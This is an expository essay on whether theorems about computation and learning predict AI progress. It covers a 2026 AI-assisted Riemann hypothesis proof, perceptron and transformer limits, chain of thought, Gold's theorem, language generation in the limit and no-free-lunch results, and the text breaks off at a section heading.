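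But a long proof need not come from blind enumeration. With 100 possible symbols there are 10^160 different lines of 80 characters, so no computer could try them all for even one line of Alpöge's 17 million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of the discovery, which describes the sort of work that Dean and Naibo contrasted with brute force. Mathematicians had long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis for function fields, a different kind of number system. One proof, due to Sergei Stepanov, counts how many times certain expressions vanish at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work to a promising setting for the analogy. Claude then proposed imitating the missing ingredient with a long chain of "theta lifts", a tool from a different part of number theory.

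Claude generated many ideas and tested them, which someone could still call brute force. Dean and Naibo applied that label to the cap-set work, where a language model guided the search. But if the term is used that broadly, it also covers a person trying one approach after another at a blackboard, and it no longer identifies a class of problems that machines can't solve.

One could also defend the paper by pointing to human involvement. Alpöge is an expert, he chose the direction, and by his own account Claude outpaced him only near the end. This would matter if the prediction had been that AI can't find proofs alone. But the paper's conclusion was about whether *applying* AI would substantially reduce the difficulty, and one mathematician working with a model solved a problem that had been open for 167 years.

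The strongest reply available to Dean and Naibo is probably that open questions never run out. They observe that mathematicians keep posing new ones, and the undecidability theorem guarantees that no fixed method will answer them all. As AI settles the questions it can, the ones that remain will be those that are hard for it, and working on them may feel as difficult as mathematics ever did. OpenAI's model reported no progress on about nine-tenths of the problems it received. This reply supports their broader thesis that settling open questions is inherently difficult, but it is little help to a forecaster because it would be equally true if AI proved ten important theorems a year or ten thousand.

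People can also read too much into the result in the other direction. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of superintelligence. Mowshowitz quotes a narrower claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that the methods should extend to anything that one can definitely test. Mathematics is an unusually favorable case because a checker like Lean can easily reject every wrong answer. The proof is weaker evidence about work where nobody has such a test.

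Dean and Naibo ended by calling for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would weight statements by how likely mathematicians are to pose them or find them important. Rabin had seen the need for one in 1974, but they knew of no systematic attempt to provide it. Until such a theory exists, forecasters have to rely on track records and judgment, which were also badly off on the Riemann hypothesis. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a resolution was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that some of those forecasts were probably out of date. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent.

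Within days of the proof, a real-money market priced the chance that someone resolves P versus NP before 2028 at more than 50 percent, up from 5 percent a week earlier. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the jump an overreaction. By Dean and Naibo's measure, P ≠ NP looks harder than the Riemann hypothesis, because its simplest known form is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, at Π⁰₂. After November 2026, that is a weak reason to bet against a proof. The theorems that rule out whole families of techniques for P versus NP are a better reason, because they concern this problem and the methods someone might use on it.

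## Theorems about one architecture: perceptrons and transformers

Gödel's and Turing's theorems apply to every program anyone could write, while other limit theorems cover only one design of machine. These narrower theorems often reveal more about current systems because they are based on how those systems work, but developers can escape them by changing the design. The two designs that have attracted most of the attention are the perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s, and the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. People have read a theorem about each design as a forecast for the whole field.

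### Perceptrons and their order

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A threshold unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. Training a network means adjusting its weights until it gives the right outputs.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron took its input from a grid of points called the retina. Each of its "association units" had fixed connections to some of the points and responded to a simple feature there. An output unit combined their signals using weights that a training rule adjusted. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark 1 machine, which had 400 retina points, 512 association units and 8 output units. An association unit could connect to at most 40 points.

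Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analyzed such machines in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They had to restrict the association units, because a single unit that took in the whole picture could answer any question about it by itself. "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory," they wrote. Their main measure was *order*, the largest number of retina points that any one of a perceptron's association units connects to. The order of a predicate, a yes-or-no question about the picture, is the lowest order of any perceptron that answers it correctly for every picture. A perceptron can answer the question by combining local evidence if the predicate's order stays the same however large the retina gets, but not if the order keeps growing.

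### XOR by hand

The best-known example is exclusive-or, or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single threshold unit computes it with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- neither input on, output 0: 0 ≤ *t*;
- only the first on, output 1: *a* > *t*;
- only the second on, output 1: *b* > *t*;
- both on, output 0: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

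Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit's signal with weight −2.

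| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

A lone threshold unit can't compute XOR, but a perceptron easily can, contrary to what people often say Minsky and Papert proved. The hidden unit above could be one of Rosenblatt's association units, connected to two points, so XOR has order 2.

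### Parity and connectedness

The serious results concern how a perceptron's requirements grow with the size of the picture. Parity, the question of whether an odd number of points are on, extends XOR to any number of points. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of parity equals the number of points in the retina, so at least one association unit must connect to every point. On the Mark 1, that unit would need 400 connections, ten times the machine's limit.

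The proof relies on symmetry. Parity depends only on *k*, the number of points that are on. Suppose a perceptron computes parity and none of its association units connects to more than *m* points. Averaging it over all rearrangements of the *n* points gives a perceptron of the same order that also computes parity, and whose total depends only on *k*. That total is a polynomial in *k* of degree at most *m*. It must be above the threshold for odd *k* and at or below it for even *k*, so it switches sides *n* times as *k* goes from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree *m* can switch sides at most *m* times, so *m* must be at least *n*.

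A figure is connected if all the points that are on form a single piece. The order of connectedness also grows with the retina, and on a grid of 100 by 100 points some units would have to connect to many hundreds of them. For perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small circle, Minsky and Papert gave a simpler argument, a larger version of the XOR contradiction. They drew four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add up. If each change alone is enough to push the total over the threshold, both together push it further over, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

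Minsky and Papert stressed that both questions are easy for an ordinary computer, which can trace a figure or count points one at a time with very little memory. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, and people can't perceive these things at a glance either. For example, nobody can see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. The theorem's importance depends on what the machine is for. Block's reply is fair if the aim is to model human vision, but it doesn't help someone who needs a machine that computes parity correctly.

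### What Minsky and Papert guessed

None of these theorems covers networks with several trainable layers. Researchers in the early 1960s already knew that such networks could compute XOR and much else, but they had no way to train them. Rosenblatt's rule would always find suitable weights for the output unit whenever such weights existed, but it could not be used to adjust a hidden unit, because nobody knew that unit's correct output.

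On this question Minsky and Papert had no proof, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They said that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem, and that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem. In a 1971 report they went further, again without proof, and wrote that they believed one kind of network with hidden units could do little more than a low-order perceptron.

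The distinction was easy to miss. Bernard Widrow, who had led a rival neural network project at Stanford, told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything, and that his own group had moved on to more complicated networks. But Widrow's group hadn't solved the problem of training multilayer networks either, so optimists and pessimists about those networks were both guessing.

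### Did the book end the funding?

According to the popular account, *Perceptrons* destroyed neural network research and its funding for more than a decade. Papert mocked that account in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, available on the site Daily Papert, by retelling it as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and one artificial, and a plot to keep the Pentagon's research money for one of them.

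Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and the dates he collected show that some of them had left neural networks before the book came out. Widrow turned to signal processing in the mid-1960s, after struggling to train multilayer networks. The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on, but he depended on the Office of Naval Research, which made grants of about $40,000 to $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, said that well before the book was published, Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums because he wasn't promising applications.

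Money was also getting tighter across the sciences. Growth in American research funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defense budget required military research to have direct military relevance. After Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, a Cornell colleague blamed the amendment for the loss of his grants.

The book still mattered. Its main arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so they could have affected funding before publication. Minsky and Papert said they had partly wanted to stop money and effort from going into misleading applications, and Minsky later recalled that there had been thousands of papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". Olazaran treats the book as the final push in a decline that was already under way. Most of his interviews took place in 1989, when neural networks were back in fashion and the people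 involved had reputations to protect, but the dates on which the two groups changed direction don't depend on how people remembered their motives.

In a 1996 article, Olazaran attributed the official reading of Minsky and Papert's study, that neural networks had to be abandoned, to the rise of symbolic AI, which programs machines with explicit symbols and rules. He argued that nothing in the study was intrinsically compelling. That seems too strong for the theorems, which are correct. But it is a good description of the step from the theorems to the prospects of neural networks in general, because only a guess about training supported that step.

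### Backpropagation

The missing training method, backpropagation, became widely known in the mid-1980s. It requires hidden units with smooth outputs. A small change to a weight usually leaves a threshold unit's output unchanged, so the output doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) replaced the threshold with an S-shaped curve, so that each unit's output varies smoothly between 0 and 1.

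Training then repeats two passes. In the forward pass, the network computes its outputs for an example. In the backward pass, the method gives each unit an error signal, δ. An output unit with target *t* gets

δ = (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*).

A hidden unit has no target, so its signal comes from the units it feeds:

δ = *o*(1 − *o*) × (the sum of each of those units' δ times the connecting weight).

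Each weight then changes by a small constant times the δ of the receiving unit times the output of the sending unit. This procedure applies the chain rule from calculus backward, one layer at a time, and takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

The procedure can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, and many people expected this to make it fail. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and got stuck only twice. One run succeeded after 558 sweeps through the four input patterns. They also trained networks on parity with up to eight inputs. In the solution these networks learned, the hidden units count how many inputs are on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their signals to get 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) added a network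 with only two hidden units that learned to recognize whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical. They offered no guarantee that the method would always work, but concluded in the 1985 report that Minsky and Papert's "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced".

The parity theorem still holds. Every hidden unit in the parity networks connects to every input, as Minsky and Papert had proved that at least one unit must. Rumelhart and colleagues dropped the requirement that units be local. A forecaster who bet in 1969 that nobody would have a widely used way to train multilayer networks for another ten years would have won, but the theorem gave no grounds for choosing ten years over two or fifty. In the 1988 expanded edition of their book, Minsky and Papert also wrongly predicted that networks trained with backpropagation would fail on large problems; developers now use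 it to train language models.

Adding layers is another way around the parity theorem. A network can take the XOR of each pair of inputs, then the XOR of each pair of results, and so on. Eight inputs take three rounds and 1,024 take ten, and no unit needs more than a few connections. But the number of rounds has to grow with the number of inputs, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

### What one pass through a transformer can do

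A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention passes information between tokens, and further arithmetic updates each list. One pass through all the layers produces one new token. Each layer updates all the lists at the same time, which suits modern chips, but a pass contains only a fixed number of successive stages. Meta's small model Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, whether its input is a sentence or a book.

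Michael Hahn proved one of the first limits of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). He considered "hard" attention, where each attention operation takes information only from the highest-scoring position. For any such transformer, he showed how to fix a small share of the input symbols so that they draw the attention and the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols. Flipping any other unfixed symbol changes the parity of the input but not the transformer's answer, so no hard-attention transformer computes parity for inputs of every length. Hahn also showed that none can recognize correctly matched strings with two kinds of brackets, such as ( [ ] ), when the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. These results don't rest on any unproved conjecture.

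Real transformers use "soft" attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions. Hahn's argument is weaker for these models, showing only that a single symbol's influence shrinks as the input grows. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed by hand a soft-attention transformer that computes parity exactly, although ordinary training tends not to produce one.

Changing the task also matters. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that if brackets never nest more than *D* deep, a hard-attention network with *D* + 1 layers can recognize the correctly matched strings. With soft attention, two layers are enough to generate such strings for any fixed *D*. People rarely nest clauses more than a few deep, so the bounded task is arguably the better model of human language.

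### Merrill and Sabharwal's conditional result

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a broader limit in a 2023 paper. They allowed soft attention and assumed that the transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can simulate any such transformer. Its gates may count how many of their inputs are on, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input's length. The class of problems that these circuits solve is called TC⁰.

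That result is unconditional, but showing that a transformer can't do a particular task in one pass also requires knowing that the task is outside TC⁰. For the interesting tasks, this depends on conjectures. One example is a shell game with five cups, where the input is a long list of rearrangements and the question is where each cup ends up. This task is outside TC⁰ if, as most researchers believe, TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Another example is computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, which is outside TC⁰ if L ≠ P, meaning that some problems solvable in polynomial time need more than a logarithmic amount of memory.

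The complexity results of 2026, including VP ≠ VNP and the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, leave both conjectures open. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't establish L ≠ P. But few researchers expect either conjecture to be false, and a forecaster has more reason to worry about how the theorem applies to real models.

The theorem applies as the input grows without limit while the network stays the same, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail. In the shell game, a network could combine neighboring rearrangements in pairs and then combine the results the same way, as in the parity example, so ten rounds would handle 1,024 rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that tasks like this can be solved if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They proved the same for deciding whether a network of points is connected,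 which is closely related to Minsky and Papert's problem. Handling inputs twice as long may therefore take only a few more layers.

### Writing down the steps

Most language models can get around this limit more easily by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that they read before giving an answer. Each token comes from another full pass through the model, and that pass can build on everything written before it. In the shell game, the model can write down the positions of the cups after each rearrangement, so no single pass has to do more than one small update, however long the list of rearrangements is.

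In a second paper, first posted in 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps, given slight changes to the standard transformer design. With *n* as the length of the input:

- About log *n* written steps add very little power.
- About *n* steps are enough for any task that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading of the input, which includes the shell game.
- If the number of steps may be any polynomial in *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

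The last result means that the single-pass limit no longer applies to any problem computer scientists usually consider tractable, as long as the model can write enough text.

A long chain of thought is slow on any hardware, because a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to produce its own text one token at a time. If tracking one rearrangement takes ten tokens, a list of 10,000 takes 100,000 tokens. The total work of attention over that text grows roughly as the square of its length. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. Rosenblatt's generation faced the same gap between what a network can represent and what it can learn when they worked with hidden units.

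Early experiments fit this picture, though their numbers are out of date. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models failed about 40 percent of two-step questions after answering both parts correctly, and that this rate didn't fall as the models got larger. The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that prompting the company's largest language model to write out its reasoning raised its score on a set of school math problems from about 18 percent to 57 percent. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 55 and 59 percent of the time. These experiments can't show that the fixed number of layers caused the errors, since poor training could produce the same pattern. But the theory would lead us to expect the gain from written steps, and in 2024 AI companies began selling models trained to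 reason at length.

### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in the short paper *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, use the limits of a single pass to argue that AI agents are unreliable in principle. Their argument starts from the amount of computation in a pass rather than the number of successive stages. They estimate that a pass over *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, takes about *N*² × *d* operations, whatever the input is about. They report that Llama 3.2 3B always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on an input of 17 tokens, whether the text asks for an explanation of renewable energy or poses an algebra problem.

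Sikka and Sikka's Theorem 1 states that if a prompt of length *N* contains a task of complexity *n*³ or higher, where *n* is smaller than *N*, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate" in its response. The proof cites the time-hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns (1965), which shows that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one. They reason that the model therefore can't carry out a task that needs more than *N*² × *d* steps. They add that one agent can't in general check another's work on such a task, because the checker has the same limit.

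Their definition of hallucination is unusually broad, covering both false answers and correct ones that the model reached without carrying out the required computation. So even if the theorem were true as stated, it wouldn't imply that the answers are wrong.

The formula *N*² × *d* also falls far short of the operation count that Sikka and Sikka report. Llama 3.2 3B represents each token with 3,072 numbers, so for 17 tokens the formula gives about 900,000 operations. The reported count is more than 100,000 times larger. It is close to two operations per token for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights, and so grows in proportion to *N*, not *N*². The quadratic term becomes important only for very long inputs. This doesn't affect claims about how the count grows as inputs lengthen without limit, but it makes the formula a poor guide to what a given model can do with a given prompt.

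Several of the paper's examples also fail to support the theorem:

- **Matrix multiplication.** The schoolbook method for two *n*-by-*n* tables takes about *n*³ steps. But a prompt that contains both tables has at least 2*n*² tokens. For *n* = 100 that is 20,000 tokens, so *N*² is 400 million, while *n*³ is only one million. By the paper's own measure, a single pass has plenty of computation to spare. The schoolbook method isn't the fastest one either.
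- **Counting strings.** Listing every string of *k* tokens takes exponentially many steps, because the list itself is exponentially long. Sikka and Sikka say that a model can't correctly work out *how many* strings there are either. But the answer is just *n*^*k*, and for two tokens and length ten that is 1,024.
- **Checking a delivery route.** To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they say, an agent would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes. That holds only because they rule out shortcuts. A standard method from 1962 solves the 20-city problem exactly in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

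Merrill and Sabharwal had already made a better argument for a limit on single passes. A pass may include billions of operations and still be unable to carry out a long chain of dependent steps, because it performs most of those operations in parallel.

### Many passes and outside tools

The largest gap in the argument is that it limits the computation in one pass, not in a whole response. A model that writes 50,000 tokens makes 50,000 passes, so *N*² × *d* doesn't limit the computation behind its final answer. Sikka and Sikka discuss this objection for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which write a great deal before they answer. They promise a more rigorous analysis later, but say that "intuitively" they don't believe these models escape the limit, and give two reasons.

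Merrill and Sabharwal's second theorem shows that transformers can solve every problem in P if they may write enough steps. Each pass still has the same limited complexity, and a step of the reasoning might need more than one pass can compute. That step can be broken into smaller ones, as any computation can, just as a computer running a program for a year executes one simple instruction at a time.

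The other reason, a better one, is that models may use far fewer tokens for reasoning than many tasks require. Sikka and Sikka support this with experiments that Apple researchers published in June 2025. The experiments tested reasoning models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and accuracy collapsed as the number of disks increased. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 32,767 moves for 15 disks. At five tokens per move, a complete list would take more than 160,000 tokens, and the models in the experiment could write about 64,000. Accuracy also collapsed on smaller puzzles whose solutions would have fit, so the budget doesn't explain every failure. But a token budget is a commercial and engineering choice that changes from year to year. A forecaster can estimate its future size from trends in price and speed, and Theorem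 1 doesn't help with that estimate.

An agent that can run code doesn't even need the tokens. The model can write a program of a few lines that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks, and an ordinary computer then carries out the exponential number of moves. It can do the same for multiplying matrices or finding the shortest route through 20 cities. Theorem 1 mentions agents, but its proof assumes that everything an agent does happens within one pass of the model. Sikka and Sikka nearly concede this in their discussion, where they say their subject is individual models and accept that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". They also mention work on combining models with more rigorous software.

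That qualification got less attention than the theorem. In January 2026 *Wired* presented the paper as a mathematical case that AI agents are doomed to fail, while noting that the industry disagreed. One reply came from Harmonic, which pairs its models with the Lean checker. That reply is sound where an automatic check exists, but weaker for a task like booking a trip that the customer will enjoy. People can measure how often agents succeed on long tasks, but the paper includes no such measurements. Other theorems about false statements by language models start from different assumptions, so refuting this one would not refute them.

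The perceptron and transformer cases differ most in how long it took to get around the limit. In 1969 nobody had a good way to train hidden units, and researchers took until the 1980s to develop and popularize one. Chain-of-thought prompting was already in use when Merrill and Sabharwal published their limit on single passes, and developers were already selling reasoning models and agents that run code when Sikka and Sikka wrote. A theorem about one architecture is stronger evidence when developers have no way around the limit, or when they have reasons to keep the design anyway, as they do with search systems that store each document as a single list of numbers.

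## Learning from every possible source: Gold's theorem and no free lunch

Changing a network's design can get around a theorem about that design, but some theorems about the limits of learning cover every design because they require the learner to cope with any possible source of examples. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem allows a source designed to mislead the learner, and linguists took it as evidence that children have innate knowledge of grammar. The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s give equal weight to every possible source, including those with no pattern, and people have cited them as proof that general intelligence can't exist. Both readings need the bridging premise that real data could come from any possible source.

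### Identification in the limit

Gold treated a language as a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner knows a class of possible languages, and an adversary secretly picks one. The learner then receives strings from that language one at a time, in any order and with any number of repeats, as long as every string appears eventually. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, it always gives the same correct answer, though it need not know that it has reached that point. A class is learnable if a single learner can identify every language in it from every permitted sequence.

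Gold called such a sequence of positive examples a "text". His abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, contrasts it with an "informant" that labels every string as inside or outside the language. With an informant, a learner can identify any language in a class that, as far as anyone knows, includes every human language. A learner given only a text can't even identify all the regular languages, which are simple enough for a machine with a fixed, finite memory to recognize.

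Clark and Lappin (2010), in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, outline the proof for any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Let the infinite language be "ha", "haha", "hahaha" and so on, and suppose that some learner can identify every language in the class. The adversary can defeat it like this:

1. Show it "ha" over and over. This is a complete text for the language whose only string is "ha", so the learner must eventually guess that language.
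2. As soon as it does, show it "haha" over and over. Everything so far fits the language with those two strings, so the learner must eventually guess that one.
3. Add "hahaha" in the same way, and continue forever.

This sequence contains every string of the infinite language, so it is a valid text for that language. But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on the right answer, which contradicts the assumption that it can identify every language in the class.

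The finite languages alone are easy to learn, because the learner can guess exactly the strings it has seen. Once the infinite language is added, a learner that guesses only finite languages may have to keep changing its guess forever, while one that guesses the infinite language may be wrong and never find out. *Formal models of language learning* (Pinker, 1979) quotes Gold's explanation that after an overly broad guess, "the sample will never tell you you're wrong".

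The difficulty in Gold's theorem comes from languages that nest inside one another. Many writers have thought the theorem is about how complicated grammar is, but Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that it isn't. Any single language, however complex, can be learned by a learner that always guesses that language. An infinite class is just as easy if no two of its languages share a sentence, because one example identifies the language.

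### The argument for innate grammar

Pinker's review brought Gold's work to developmental psychologists, most of whom didn't seem to know it. Studies at the time suggested that parents rarely correct their children's grammar and that children take little notice of corrections. Children therefore seem to learn from a text, where Gold's learner fails. Since they do learn, some part of Gold's model must not apply to them. One possibility is that children consider only a narrow range of grammars. Pinker wrote that this requires "at least a weak form of nativism", the view that people are born with biases specific to language.

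The linguist Kenneth Wexler, whom Clark and Lappin quote, put the conclusion more strongly. He wrote in 1999 that "no possible learning mechanism" could master human grammars unless something seriously restricted the forms those grammars can take. If that argument worked for children, it would also work for machines, and no general-purpose program could learn human languages from example sentences.

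Gold left open how children succeed, but he suggested three explanations: the class of possible human languages might be much smaller than theories of syntax implied, children might receive corrections in a form nobody had recognized, or the texts they hear might be restricted, for example in the order of sentences. He also proved that if a suitable computable rule fixes the order of sentences, a learner can identify any language whose sentences a program can list.

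Johnson's main objection is that the argument for innateness uses "learnable" in two senses. Gold's sense is identifiability in the limit. The psychological sense, which Johnson calls acquirability, is roughly that almost any normal child in almost any normal environment will learn the language, or something close to it, between the ages of one and five. Neither implies the other. Identifiability is stricter because it requires success even on bizarre texts that no child would hear, but more lenient because it sets no deadline. By one estimate, a child needs about 4.3 million sentences. With a fixed deadline, no learner can always tell even two languages apart if they have a string in common, since an adversary can repeat that string until time runs out. Johnson compares the theorem's relevance to children with that of Gödel's theorem to calculators. No calculator can compute every truth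 of arithmetic, but this causes no trouble in normal use.

Language models write fluent, grammatical text in many languages. They learn to do so mostly from positive examples, using a training method that isn't specific to language. This refutes the broad claim that nothing can learn grammar this way without built-in knowledge of it. It doesn't settle how children learn, because developers train these models on trillions of words, far more than any child hears.

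### Restricting the source or the class

Johnson points out that Gold's theorem also covers learners that treat the long absence of a sentence as a sign that it is ungrammatical, because the adversary can hold back a grammatical sentence for as long as it likes. This strategy helps only if a sentence's absence from the source is evidence that it is ungrammatical.

James Horning studied such sources in 1969. He assumed that a grammar applies its rules with fixed probabilities and that the learner starts with a probability for each possible grammar. After each sentence, the learner updates these probabilities and guesses the most likely grammar. Horning showed that such a learner can converge on a correct grammar. Under these conditions, the learner can also learn from the sentences it doesn't hear. If a sentence makes up 1 percent of speech, the chance of not hearing it in 1,000 sentences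 is about one in 23,000. Later work by Dana Angluin, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi extended this approach. According to Clark and Lappin, it shows that classes large enough to include all human languages are learnable, given suitable restrictions on the probabilities and unlimited computation.

Granting a learner unlimited computation is a big concession. Pinker noted that a learner testing grammars one at a time would face more than 10¹⁰⁰ candidates even among very simple grammars with seven words and seven internal states. A forecaster in 1979 could reasonably have thought that learning a language from text was possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Modern networks avoid this search by adjusting their weights a little at a time, a method that Gold's and Horning's theorems don't cover.

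Restricting the class of languages also works. In 1980 Angluin characterized exactly which classes a learner can identify from a text. Roughly, each language must have a finite "telltale" set of strings that no smaller language in the class contains. Once the learner has seen the telltale, it can guess that language without the risk of guessing one that is too large. The "ha" language has no telltale in Gold's class, because any finite set of its strings is itself a smaller language in the class. In 2007 Clark and Rémi Eyraud described a more useful class, in which phrases that can replace each other in one sentence can do so in every sentence. A simple and efficient algorithm learns these languages from positive examples, and their grammars can handle relative clauses and yes-or-no questions.

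### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's adversary but changed the task so that the learner generates strings and never has to identify the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the language and hasn't yet appeared among the examples. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every list of candidate languages, even an infinite list, as long as each language is infinite.

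They illustrate the difference with sets of evenly spaced whole numbers, which either run upward from a starting point or extend forever in both directions. An adversary can prevent identification by revealing a lower number each time the learner settles on a starting point. But once 7 and 10 have appeared, the learner knows that 13, 16, 19 and so on also belong, so it can keep generating them without knowing where the set starts.

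Not every list has such a convenient pattern. Generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples can fail, because that language may be too large, and positive examples will never rule it out. The general algorithm therefore favors smaller languages. At step *t*, it takes the first *t* languages on the list and discards those that don't fit the examples. Of the remaining languages, it calls one "critical" if it is contained in every remaining language before it on the list. It then generates from the last critical language.

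This works because any candidate listed before the true language that doesn't contain all of it will eventually conflict with an example. Once all such candidates have been ruled out, the true language is critical and remains so. Any critical language later on the list lies inside it, so the algorithm then generates from either the true language or part of it, and its output belongs to the true language in both cases.

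The drawback is that this part may keep shrinking, so the output can be valid but narrow. In the extreme case, a model that only ever writes "I am a language model" is never wrong. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most collections of languages, a large class of generators, including ones that predict the next token, can't achieve full breadth without hallucinating. Breadth here means being able to produce every valid string that wasn't in the training data, and a hallucination is any output outside the target language. If the learner also sees examples labeled as invalid, breadth without hallucination becomes possible for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback given to models after their initial training may help in the same way.

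Researchers are still varying the definition of success. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) allows errors to continue forever and scores a generator by precision (how much of its output is valid) and recall (how much of the language it covers). *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) uses density to measure breadth. Limiting memory brings back impossibility results. *GenLimitLib* (2026) describes an example with only three languages on which any generator that stores only its previous guess fails.

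A forecaster should be as careful with the positive theorem as with Gold's. It sets no deadline and no limit on the number of examples, and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes that this kind of model sets aside statistical assumptions and implementation details. The theorem removes one reason to think that fluent machines were impossible, but nobody could have used it in 2017 to predict that they were about to arrive.

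### No free lunch

Gold's theorem is about the worst source, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems average over all sources. David Wolpert proved the version for learning in 1996. A learner is given some cases with yes-or-no labels and predicts the labels of unseen cases. Averaged over every possible labeling, with each weighted equally, every learner's accuracy on the unseen cases is exactly 50 percent.

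In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search, where a program tries options one at a time to find the one with the best score. All methods that never retry an option perform the same on average, if every possible assignment of scores to a finite set of options counts equally. A method that moves toward better scores therefore finds the best option no sooner, on average, than one that moves toward worse scores.

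A small example shows why the tie occurs. A lamp has been on for three nights, and three learners predict the next three. The Persister predicts on, on, on; the Contrarian predicts off, off, off; and the Alternator predicts on, off, on. The lamp could follow any of eight on-off sequences, and the table shows how many correct predictions each learner makes for each one.

| What the lamp does | Persister | Contrarian | Alternator |
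|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| on, on, off | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| on, off, on | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| on, off, off | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| off, on, on | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| off, on, off | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| off, off, on | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| off, off, off | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total out of 24** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

On any given night the lamp is on in four of the eight cases and off in the other four, so every prediction is right in half the cases. Revising the predictions after each night doesn't help, because the remaining cases still split evenly.

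Counting the eight cases equally assumes that a coin flip decides each night, so that the past contains no information about the future. The conclusion is therefore built into the average. Suppose instead that there is a 90 percent chance that the lamp stays on, with the other 10 percent spread evenly over all eight cases. The Persister would then get 95 percent of its predictions right on average, the Alternator 65 percent and the Contrarian 5 percent.

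### Compressible data

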